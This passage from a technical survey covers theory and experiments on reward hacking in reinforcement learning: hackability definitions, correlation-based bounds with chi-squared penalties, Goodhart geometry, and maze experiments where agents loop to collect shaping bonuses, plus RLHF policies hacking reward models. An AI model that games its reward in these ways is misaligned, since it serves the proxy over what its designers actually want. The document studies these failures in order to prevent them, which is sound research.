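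This argument fails for agents that choose actions based only on their current state, because they can't remember the coin toss. In a hallway, an agent that picks a direction once and keeps to it behaves very differently from one that picks again at each step.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a different proof of Theorem 1 that also covers errors in a simulator. If an agent trains in a simulator whose transitions are slightly wrong, some policy change will improve performance in the simulator but worsen it in reality, unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or the policies all have the same value.

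Ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the problem, even though a good training algorithm won't settle on them. In Corollary 2, Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains for the set of policies whose value is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. It also remains for the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. This is because both sets contain an open subset, however small the margin.

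The cleaning robot example again shows why. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen gets the best possible score, 2. Its true value under [1, 1, 1] is also 2. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 95% of the time, scores 1.95 on the proxy but has a true value of 2.95. Both policies score within 0.05 of the best proxy value, and each makes the same choice in any given room at least 95% of the time. Yet switching from the second policy to the first lowers the true value by 0.95.

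### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there may be no small policy change that raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. If the agent is limited to these, then by Theorem 2 every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

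The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until it becomes its own negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies have to tie before their ranking can reverse, so the proof stops at the first tie, when no ranking has reversed yet. For example, if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], gradually lowering the kitchen's reward from 3 changes no ranking until it reaches 2.5, where the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together. So [1, 1.5, 2.5] is an unhackable proxy, but lowering the kitchen's reward any further would reverse that ranking.

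The path must not pass through a trivial reward before it reaches that first tie, but Skalse and colleagues missed a case in which it has to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or make them equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial respectively. The correction is minor, because the visit counts of three or more policies usually don't lie on one line.

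The proxy [1, 1.5, 2.5] is also a simplification of the true reward. It makes some unequal policies equal, but it never makes equal policies unequal or reverses a ranking. An unhackable proxy need not be a simplification. For example, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, which are equally good under the true reward.

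Some rewards have no non-trivial simplification, and Theorem 3 provides a test for this. The test takes the number of independent ways in which the policies' visit counts differ and subtracts the number of independent ways in which policies of equal value differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the result is at least two. The robot's choices differ in three ways, one for each room. Under [1, 1.5, 3], no two choices have equal value, so the result is three and a non-trivial simplification exists. Under [1, 1, 1], the robot can swap the attic for the bedroom, or the bedroom for the kitchen, without changing its reward. Subtracting these two differences leaves one, so no non-trivial simplification exists, because a proxy that keeps the three rooms equal can only be a multiple of [1, 1, 1].

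Skalse and colleagues also worked through a small environment by computer. An agent moves between two rooms, A and B, starting in either with equal probability. At each step it chooses which room to be in next, and the discount factor is 0.5. It has four deterministic policies, with these visit counts:

| Policy | Stay in A | Go from A to B | Go from B to A | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
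| Always choose B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Never move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four policies can be put in 24 different orders, but only 12 of them correspond to any reward function. The reason is that the rows are not independent. Adding the rows for "always choose A" and "always choose B" gives the same numbers as 1.5 times "never move" plus 0.5 times "always move", so whatever the rewards are,

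$$J_{A} + J_{B} = 1.5\,J_{\text{never}} + 0.5\,J_{\text{always}}.$$

The average value of choosing A and choosing B therefore lies between the values of never moving and always moving. No reward function can make choosing A and choosing B both better than the other two policies.

The same equation limits which policies a simplification can make equal. Suppose the true order, from worst to best, is always choose A, never move, always choose B, always move. The designer can make the two worst policies equal by giving 3 for going from A to B, 2 for going from B to A, 1 for staying in B and nothing for staying in A. The four values are then 1, 1, 3 and 5. The two best policies can also be made equal. The two in the middle cannot, because the value of "always choose A" would then be halfway between their shared value and that of "always move", which would wrongly rank it above "never move". In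 each of the 12 possible orders, exactly two of the six pairs can be made equal, and making three policies equal forces the fourth to be equal too.

This example also shows a mistake in the paper's statement of Theorem 3. The theorem uses the number of independent visit-count vectors, three here, when it should use the number of independent differences between policies, two here. With the printed count, the test would wrongly imply that an order with one tie can be simplified further. Corollary 3 states that every finite set of two or more policies with distinct values allows a non-trivial simplification. It fails for the same reason when there are only two policies.

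If a set of policies is infinite but contains no open subset, the proxy may or may not be hackable. Suppose policies X, Y and Z have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy raises Z to 1 so that it ties with Y. The proxy is unhackable if the agent can choose only X or any mixture of Y and Z. If the agent can also mix X and Z, it could follow X a quarter of the time and Z otherwise. That mixture has a proxy value of 1.25 and a true value of 0.5, while Y is worth 1 under both, so the proxy is hackable.

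The result for finite sets is of limited use to a designer. It guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. The proxy must also not reverse the ranking of any two policies in the set, and a grid of 81 cells with four possible moves has $4^{81}$ deterministic policies, or about $6 \times 10^{48}$. Many training algorithms gradually change action probabilities, so the agent also passes through policies outside the finite set.

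### Which dense rewards escape the theorem

A potential-based bonus shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the shaped reward is equivalent to the base reward and the pair is unhackable on every set of policies.

Very little else is equivalent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a theorem from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that lists all the possibilities. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when a designer can get from one to the other by three operations:

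- adding a potential-based bonus;
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, for example by giving 2 for one result of a coin toss and 0 for the other instead of 1 for each.

Together with Theorem 1, this means that a dense proxy on a wide range of policies is trivial, is hackable, or can be built from the true reward by these three operations.

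Visit counts explain why potentials are the exception. The counts must satisfy one equation per state, linking visits to arrivals, so there is one direction per state in which they can't change. A potential assigns one number to each state, and potential-based bonuses point exactly along those blocked directions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly proves that a reward change shifts the return of every episode from a given starting state by the same constant only if the change is potential-based. For episodes that end, equivalence again requires a final potential of zero, a condition that *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) includes in its definition of shaping.

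The converse that Ng and colleagues proved is about the best policy, while Theorem 1 is about the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged for every base reward exactly when it leaves the whole ranking unchanged, and that both hold exactly when the bonus alone gives every policy the same value. For one particular base reward, a bonus can keep the best policy and still be hackable, as the 0.02 bonus in the corridor is.

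The theorem applies regardless of how often the reward arrives. A sparse reward from a flawed test suite is hackable for the same reason as a badly chosen bonus for partial progress, so the theorem is not evidence that dense rewards are more dangerous than sparse ones. It does show that a designer can't make a dense reward safe in this strict sense by making it nearly right, because any extra term that affects the ranking makes the pair hackable, no matter how small its weight.

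### What the strict definition leaves out

That last consequence is also a reason to doubt the definition. Suppose a designer adds an energy penalty of at most 0.0001 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The penalties in an episode add up to at most 0.01, so a policy change that raises the proxy value can't lower the true value by more than that. The pair still counts as hackable, just as it would if the agent could lose everything. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes its own definition and that of Skalse and colleagues as binary and restrictive, because small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice.

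Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value as just as much of a problem as the reverse. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy value and a very high true value. That possibility alone makes a dishwashing reward hackable, although no robot will solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy is a more realistic concern when it is simple, because an agent may find it early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then move on to a policy with a higher proxy value and a lower true value.

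The deeper limitation is that the definition ignores which policies training is likely to reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that while an unhackable pair guarantees that no hacking will occur, a hackable pair is far from guaranteeing that it will. They report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found reward hacking in five of the nine settings built to study it, and they suggest that future work could disregard small losses of true value or weight each reversal by the probability that training will encounter it.

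The theorem may also not strictly apply to agents that use neural networks. In an environment with more states than the network has parameters, the network can't set the action probabilities in each state independently, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all policies, with no open subset. A proxy is still likely to be hackable, however. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases its proof on gradients, the directions in which each value rises fastest, and the first part of that argument also works for a network's parameters. If the two gradients point in different directions at even one setting of the parameters, and neither is zero, some small adjustment raises the proxy value and lowers the true one. A proxy can avoid this only if its gradient points in the same direction as the true reward's at every setting where both are nonzero.

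Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) criticise this definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They write that it makes a proxy unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which they call "clearly too restrictive". This slightly overstates the result, because it leaves out potential-based bonuses and finite sets of policies, but the criticism holds for most proxies that designers use. They want a definition to do two things that this one doesn't. First, it should distinguish a reasonable proxy from an unrelated reward. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will behave terribly, but nobody would call this hacking, because the reward was never a plausible proxy. Second, it should set a threshold below which the true reward counts as poor, so that mediocre behaviour doesn't automatically count as hacking.

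These demands are reasonable for a definition meant to recognize hacking when it happens. Skalse and colleagues wanted a condition under which a designer would not need to worry about hacking at all, and a strict condition suits that purpose. But almost no proxy meets it, so a designer learns very little about a particular proxy from finding that it fails.

The definition becomes easy to satisfy when the set of policies is small. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply it to just two policies, the trained policy and a trusted reference policy. Their method corrects a proxy using people's judgements of which behaviour is better. They prove that once further corrections stop changing the trained policy, the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable on these two policies. The proof assumes, among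 other things, that the judgements contain no errors. In practice, the result guarantees that the trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward, but it doesn't cover any other policy the agent might learn if training continued.

### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that a reward function must either encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Designers often hope to specify a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without describing everything else that people care about. But if the true reward covers those broader concerns, the reward for the narrow task is a proxy for it, and by the theorem the two are hackable. Since encoding broad human values may be intractable, the authors suggest that alternatives to optimizing a reward may be more promising.

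The argument does not show that narrow tasks are dangerous. The robot that solves climate change is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable, but Skalse and colleagues do not consider that case a concern. Showing danger would require a policy change that training is likely to make, such as washing the dishes faster by breaking some of them. Such changes are easy to imagine, but whether they occur depends on the task and the algorithm, which the theorem does not cover. Skalse and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions for this reason.

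Skalse and colleagues are more confident about learned reward models, which they call almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimize. They are right that these models are almost certainly hackable, because a model trained on a finite number of judgements will hardly ever match the true ranking of all policies. But it doesn't follow that optimizing them is unsafe, since Skalse and colleagues themselves note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They also observe that people had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deploying it.

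Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers who do optimize a proxy can prevent hacking by limiting either the policies available to the agent or how far it optimizes. Corollary 2 shows that keeping only good policies is not enough. The limit has to exclude the policies that score too high on the proxy, and designers can't identify those from the proxy scores alone.

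## Later theory: how much true reward can be lost

Under the strict definition, an energy penalty that can reduce true reward by a hundredth of a point is as much a failure as a bonus that ruins the whole task. Later researchers therefore asked how much true reward an agent can lose by optimizing a proxy, and what determines the size of that loss.

The simplest way to limit the loss of true reward, used earlier for the energy penalty, is to add up the largest possible error at every step. For the corridor with a bonus of 0.02, this gives a limit of 2, which is useless because the whole task is worth only 0.91. A sparse proxy that overstates the reward by 0.02 once, at the end, can reduce true reward by at most 0.02. Density weakens the guarantee because small errors add up. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that in many realistic cases a proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in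 some states, so this approach gives no useful limit.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In one simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers, and the goal is short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. But cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramp by stopping there. Traffic on the highway then speeds past, while the cars behind them on the ramp wait forever.

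Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this idea. They compute the ordinary correlation $r$ between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. They call a proxy reasonable if $r$ is positive. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for a reasonable proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for it.

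The corridor shows how this differs from the strict definition. With the 0.02 bonus, the best policy still walks straight to the goal, so the proxy is no longer hackable. With the 0.1 bonus, the best policy paces next to the goal and never finishes, so the proxy is hackable relative to any reference policy that ever arrives. Yet if the reference policy walks straight to the goal, and the steps after it arrives count as having zero reward, the correlation for the 0.1 bonus is about 0.97. Correlation weights each step by how often the reference policy takes it, but an agent exploits a repeatable bonus by taking the steps that earn it more often.

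### The bound and where it comes from

A guarantee therefore has to include how far the policy moves. Scale the visit counts so that they add up to 1 and call them $\mu$, so that a policy's value is its average reward per step. Standardize both rewards by subtracting their mean under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviation there, $\sigma_P$ or $\sigma_T$. Call the results $Z_P$ and $Z_T$. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is

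$$e = Z_P - r Z_T.$$

Under the reference policy, $e$ has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. Under a new policy $\pi$, the averages satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z_P] = r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z_T] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

An agent hacks the proxy by raising $e$ instead of $Z_T$. To do that it has to shift its visits towards places where $e$ is high, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what it can gain from a shift of a given size:

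$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does. Writing $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_T$ for the changes in proxy and true value relative to the reference policy, and rearranging, gives the theorem:

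$$\frac{\Delta_T}{\sigma_T} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose a household robot chooses among the same three actions on every turn. The proxy reward is a camera's score for how tidy the room looks, and the true reward measures how good the result is for the owner. Tidying earns 1 point under both rewards and idling earns 0. Sweeping everything off the table onto the floor behind it earns a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −2. If the reference policy tidies on 49.5% of turns, idles on 49.5% and sweeps the table on 1%, the correlation between the two rewards under that policy is about 0.73.

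| Policy | Proxy value | True value | Change in true value | Lower limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.515 | 0.475 | | |
| Always tidy | 1 | 1 | +0.53 | +0.18 |
| Always sweep the table | 2 | −2 | −2.48 | −3.02 |

Training on the camera's score alone produces a robot that always sweeps the table. Laidlaw and colleagues instead suggest maximizing the proxy value minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_P\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is about 0.36 here. The best policy then tidies on about 95% of turns and sweeps the table on the other 5%, so the penalty doesn't prevent misbehavior on individual turns. It does protect the total true value, which is about 0.86, well above the reference policy's, even though the robot sweeps the table five times as often as under the reference policy.

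The designer usually can't compute $r$ without access to the true reward. But $\lambda$ never needs to exceed $\sigma_P$, which the designer can measure.

The factor $1/r$ makes it look as if a worse proxy would guarantee a larger gain. Laidlaw and colleagues rule this out by showing that the guaranteed gain, in units of $\sigma_T$, never exceeds

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The fraction is 0.43 for the robot's camera and 0.05 for a proxy with a correlation of 0.1. They also show that for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. Maximizing the lower limit is therefore safe but may not improve on the reference policy. If a good policy requires an action that the reference policy never takes, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the theorem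 doesn't apply.

The theorem covers both sparse and dense proxies. It is most useful for the repeatable bonuses found only in dense rewards, because an agent that paces back and forth to collect them greatly changes the visit counts, even when each bonus is small.

### Visit counts or action probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model against a learned reward model. They already penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, but they measure this by comparing the two policies' action probabilities, typically with the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the probability ratio.

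Small changes in action probabilities can have large consequences over a long episode. Suppose an agent walks along a safe path and leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step, after which it can't return. If training raises that probability to 0.02, the action probabilities barely change, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, the share of its discounted time that the agent spends on the path falls from about 50% to 34%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy whose doses were only slightly lower than the reference policy's let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range.

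They prove that this weakness affects a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, however the designer scales them. For each such penalty, some environment has a correlated proxy for which a policy improves the penalized score but lowers the true value. They choose the environment after fixing the penalty, so a designer who tunes the penalty for one environment may still avoid hacking there.

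For language models that write a single response, the choice makes no difference. If the whole response counts as one action, the two distances are equal, and if each token counts as an action, the two KL divergences are equal because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The proof does not apply when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the replies it receives are partly random.

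Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer chi-squared to KL because it penalizes unusual behaviour much more heavily. The weight on an action grows with the probability ratio under chi-squared, but only with the logarithm of that ratio under KL. If a robot sweeps the table 100 times as often as the reference policy, sweeping gets a weight of 100 under chi-squared and about 4.6 under KL.

### What the experiments found

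Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. Besides traffic and insulin, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political downside of lockdowns, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and RLHF. In the grid world, the proxy gives the robot too much reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on it without a penalty led to a much lower true reward.

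Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the ratio of their visit counts. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs for the best setting of each type of penalty.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
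|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent | not trained |

Penalizing visit counts worked better in all four settings where the two types of penalty differ. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it improved on the reference policy by about 85% as much as training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, it improved by only about a fifth as much, probably because good policies there are too unlike the reference policy.

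These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer can't do that, and the choice matters a lot. In the traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on visit counts gave a true reward of −1.15 thousand at its best strength and −54.35 thousand at a quarter of it. The strongest setting wasn't always safe either. With $\lambda$ set to $\sigma_P$ in the insulin simulation, the median was −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy. An exact optimum at that strength can't do worse than the reference policy, so the shortfall must come from imperfect training or errors in estimating the visit counts.

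The RLHF test used a large reward model as the true reward and a much smaller one as the proxy. The chi-squared and KL penalties did almost equally well at their best settings (16.94 and 16.81). A separate language model preferred the responses from after training to those from before it about 53% of the time with chi-squared and 52% with KL. One of the five KL runs still ended in hacking, with a win rate of 12%. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the large reward model because they found that a policy could hack it too, so even the "true" reward in this test is a proxy.

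### Why low training error is not enough

A developer who trains a reward model can measure its error on held-out examples. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the true reward there, the correlation $r$ in their definition is at least $1-\varepsilon$. So an accurate reward model is a strongly correlated proxy, but only for behaviour like that in its training data.

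The robot example shows that a proxy can be accurate on average and still lead to a large loss of true reward. Suppose the camera's score comes from a learned model, and the reference policy sweeps the table on one turn in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The mean squared error is then 0.0016, less than 1% of the variance of the true reward, and the correlation is above 0.99. The best policy under the model still sweeps the table on every turn. Its true value is −2, while always tidying is worth 1, so its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true value, is 3. Making sweeping even rarer under the reference policy would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero but leave the regret at 3. Only the rise in $\chi^2$, from 99 to 9,999, indicates the problem.

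The error would be more informative if the reference policy took every possible action reasonably often, because $\chi^2$ could then never be very large. But a language model's training data can include only a tiny fraction of possible responses. This problem affects reward models that score whole responses just as much as process reward models.

Collecting new judgements as the policy changes is another way to limit regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for a variant of their method, total regret grows more slowly than the number of training rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a true return that is linear in known features.

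### Why true reward rises and then falls

The correlation between two rewards depends on the choice of reference policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the angle between the two reward vectors, which doesn't depend on a reference policy. It first removes the components of each vector in directions where changing the policy can't change the visit counts. The angle is then zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so the angle between a reward and the same reward with a potential-based bonus added is zero, however large the bonus.

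The possible visit counts form a convex shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. For example, if a robot makes a single decision, whether to clean the attic, clean the bedroom or rest, its visit counts are three probabilities that add up to 1, so the shape is a triangle. Suppose the proxy reward is 2 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for resting, while the true reward is 1, 2 and 0. The angle between the two rewards, measured in the plane of the triangle, is 60 degrees. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest.

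| Stage | Attic | Bedroom | Rest | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot stops resting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot spends less time resting and more in the attic, which raises both the true and proxy values. Once it no longer rests at all, it has reached an edge of the triangle. It can then raise the proxy value only by spending less time in the bedroom, which lowers the true value until the whole gain is lost.

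The same thing can happen in any finite environment. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy is inside the shape, the true value rises along the first stretch. Each time the path reaches a new face it has to turn, and the true value may fall in the new direction. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks from one stretch to the next. The path therefore turns further and further from the direction of the proxy, and the true value becomes more likely to fall as training continues. Real training algorithms follow the steepest path only approximately.

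To measure how often such falls occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random environments with random true rewards. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. That figure includes falls of any size and pools proxies of very different densities. Designers also don't write proxies at random, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real ones fail.

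### A stopping rule and its cost

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, the geometry also gives a point at which to stop. A change of policy is a move through the space of visit counts. Some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy falls during the move if the move itself is more than $90^\circ - \theta$ away from the proxy's direction. In terms of quantities the designer can compute, this means stopping before the first move for which

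$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy value}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_P\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_P\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow after the projection. For the robot, the right-hand side is about 1.22. The ratio is 1.41 while the robot is giving up rest and 0.71 once it starts taking time from the bedroom, so the rule stops training at exactly the right moment.

But suppose the owner wants the attic cleaned and would rather the robot stayed out of the bedroom, so the true reward is 1, −1 and 0. This reward is also 60 degrees from the proxy, but on the other side. The rule stops training at the same point, where the true value is 0.33, although further training would have raised it to 1. The designer can't distinguish the two cases by the angle alone, so the rule has to be safe in the worse one.

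In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It gave up less when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a fall is essential. The method relies on a correct value for $\theta$, and if the designer underestimates this angle, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. In large environments, estimating visit counts also takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

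All of this applies to any proxy, and nothing in the geometry depends on how often the reward arrives.

### When leaving something out costs without limit

With a finite number of states, finite rewards and discounting, an agent can lose only a limited amount of true reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world without such a limit. The world's state is a list of attributes, and a person prefers more of each. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

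As long as an attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum, the robot can reduce that attribute to increase one the proxy includes. So if the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

In their example, a system that recommends content affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. If its proxy is revenue plus engagement, optimizing the proxy can at first raise utility to as much as 20, when all four equal 5. Optimizing further raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each but reduces the other two to zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1, less than at the start.

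The loss in this example is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. By the main theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly, going too far in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns and uses at least a fixed amount of resources per unit.

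Suppose the robot can trade two attributes, $x$ and $y$, one for one, so that $y = -x$, and the person's utility is $2 - e^{-x} - e^{-y}$. If the proxy includes only $x$, then raising $x$ from −1 to 0 increases utility from −1.09 to 0. Raising $x$ further to 1 brings utility back to −1.09, and at $x = 5$ utility is about −146. Changing the optimization algorithm doesn't help, because any algorithm that keeps raising $x$ also lowers $y$.

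The theorem doesn't apply if the omitted attribute has a high enough minimum. It also assumes that reducing any omitted attribute frees resources for the others, which may not be true of everything a designer leaves out. It describes where optimization ends up but not how soon the losses begin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid the loss by changing the proxy over time, if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast. The proxy should always contain the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, when an extra unit of resources put into them adds seven times as much utility as one put into diversity or well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, this advantage is gone, and the person should stop the system or change its proxy. If the robot can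 also keep omitted attributes constant, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best possible state. Keeping them constant is hard, because the designer would need to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The theorem applies to any incomplete proxy, but it is especially relevant to dense rewards built as weighted sums. Designers often respond to a failure by adding a term for whatever the agent neglected. Under the theorem's conditions, this doesn't remove the danger if the proxy still omits an attribute that can fall far enough.

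## Controlled experiments in simulated worlds

Researchers can use a simulator to test whether a learning algorithm will exploit a flawed reward. Because they write the true reward themselves, they can hide it from the agent and still measure it for any policy that training produces.

### The same maze with different bonuses

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the cleanest test of the shaping theorem, training 160 agents in two nine-by-nine mazes. In one maze, a wall with a single opening separates the start from the goal. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode, and each episode lasts at most 324 steps. The agents have no memory and see only a square patch of the maze, either five or seven cells wide.

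For each maze and width of view, the researchers varied only the reward, training every agent with the same algorithm (PPO) and settings for three million steps. Each condition had ten runs. The researchers registered their main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs began, and they scored every agent on the task alone, without bonuses, in mazes it had not trained on.

The table gives the results for the wider view. A run counts as "never learned" if its final success rate was below 10%. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

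| Bonus | Wall maze: final success | Lava maze: final success | Lava maze: runs that never learned | Lava maze: early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance, progress only | 0% | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| Straight-line distance, potential-based | 97% | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path distance, potential-based | 98% | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |

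The two straight-line bonuses contain the same information about distance, but the progress-only version doesn't penalize moving away, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned its task. When these agents always took their most probable action, nearly every episode contained a loop. If the true success rate were one run in seven, all 20 runs would fail less than 5% of the time.

Without discounting, episodes that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses under the progress-only form and 2.05 to 2.50 under the potential-based form. Pacing between two neighbouring cells can't explain the larger total, because at 0.118 per round of six actions it earns at most 6.4 in 324 steps. The agents must have walked longer loops, which need fewer turns. With discounting, 11 points spread evenly over an episode are worth about 3.3, while an agent that walks straight to the goal gets less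 than 2 from the bonuses and the goal together. Looping was therefore the better policy under this reward, and PPO had optimized the reward correctly. However, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried only one size of bonus, and a small enough one might have done no harm, as in the corridor.

### What the potential-based form did not prevent

The potential-based form removed the profitable loops, but it helped learning only when the potential pointed the right way. In the lava maze, agents without a bonus mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The shortest-path potential leads through it and raised the success rate, averaged over training, from 56% to 84%. That increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), but a similar increase with the narrower view was clearer (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential often points into the lava and gave no detectable benefit. In the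 wall maze with the narrower view, it slowed learning, lowering the average success rate from 94% to 82%.

It also more than doubled early deaths. As with the pit in the corridor, the potential in the lava is zero, so an agent halfway to the goal gets a larger immediate bonus for stepping into the lava (about 0.5) than for stepping towards the goal (at most 0.12). The shortest-path potential has the same flaw, and with the narrower view it raised early deaths from 18.7% to 43.0%.

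Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential on cells next to lava. Early deaths stayed at 56.3%, and learning was no faster. The agent loses reward when it enters such a cell, but it gets the same amount back by stepping into the lava, because the potential there is zero.

The low death rate with the progress-only bonus is no sign of safety either, since those agents spent their episodes walking in circles.

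One failure remains unexplained. In the wall maze with the narrower view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential looped and never learned, while every agent without a bonus learned. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. This suggested that the cause might be the small positive bonus that a negative potential gives on every step, even to an agent that stands still.

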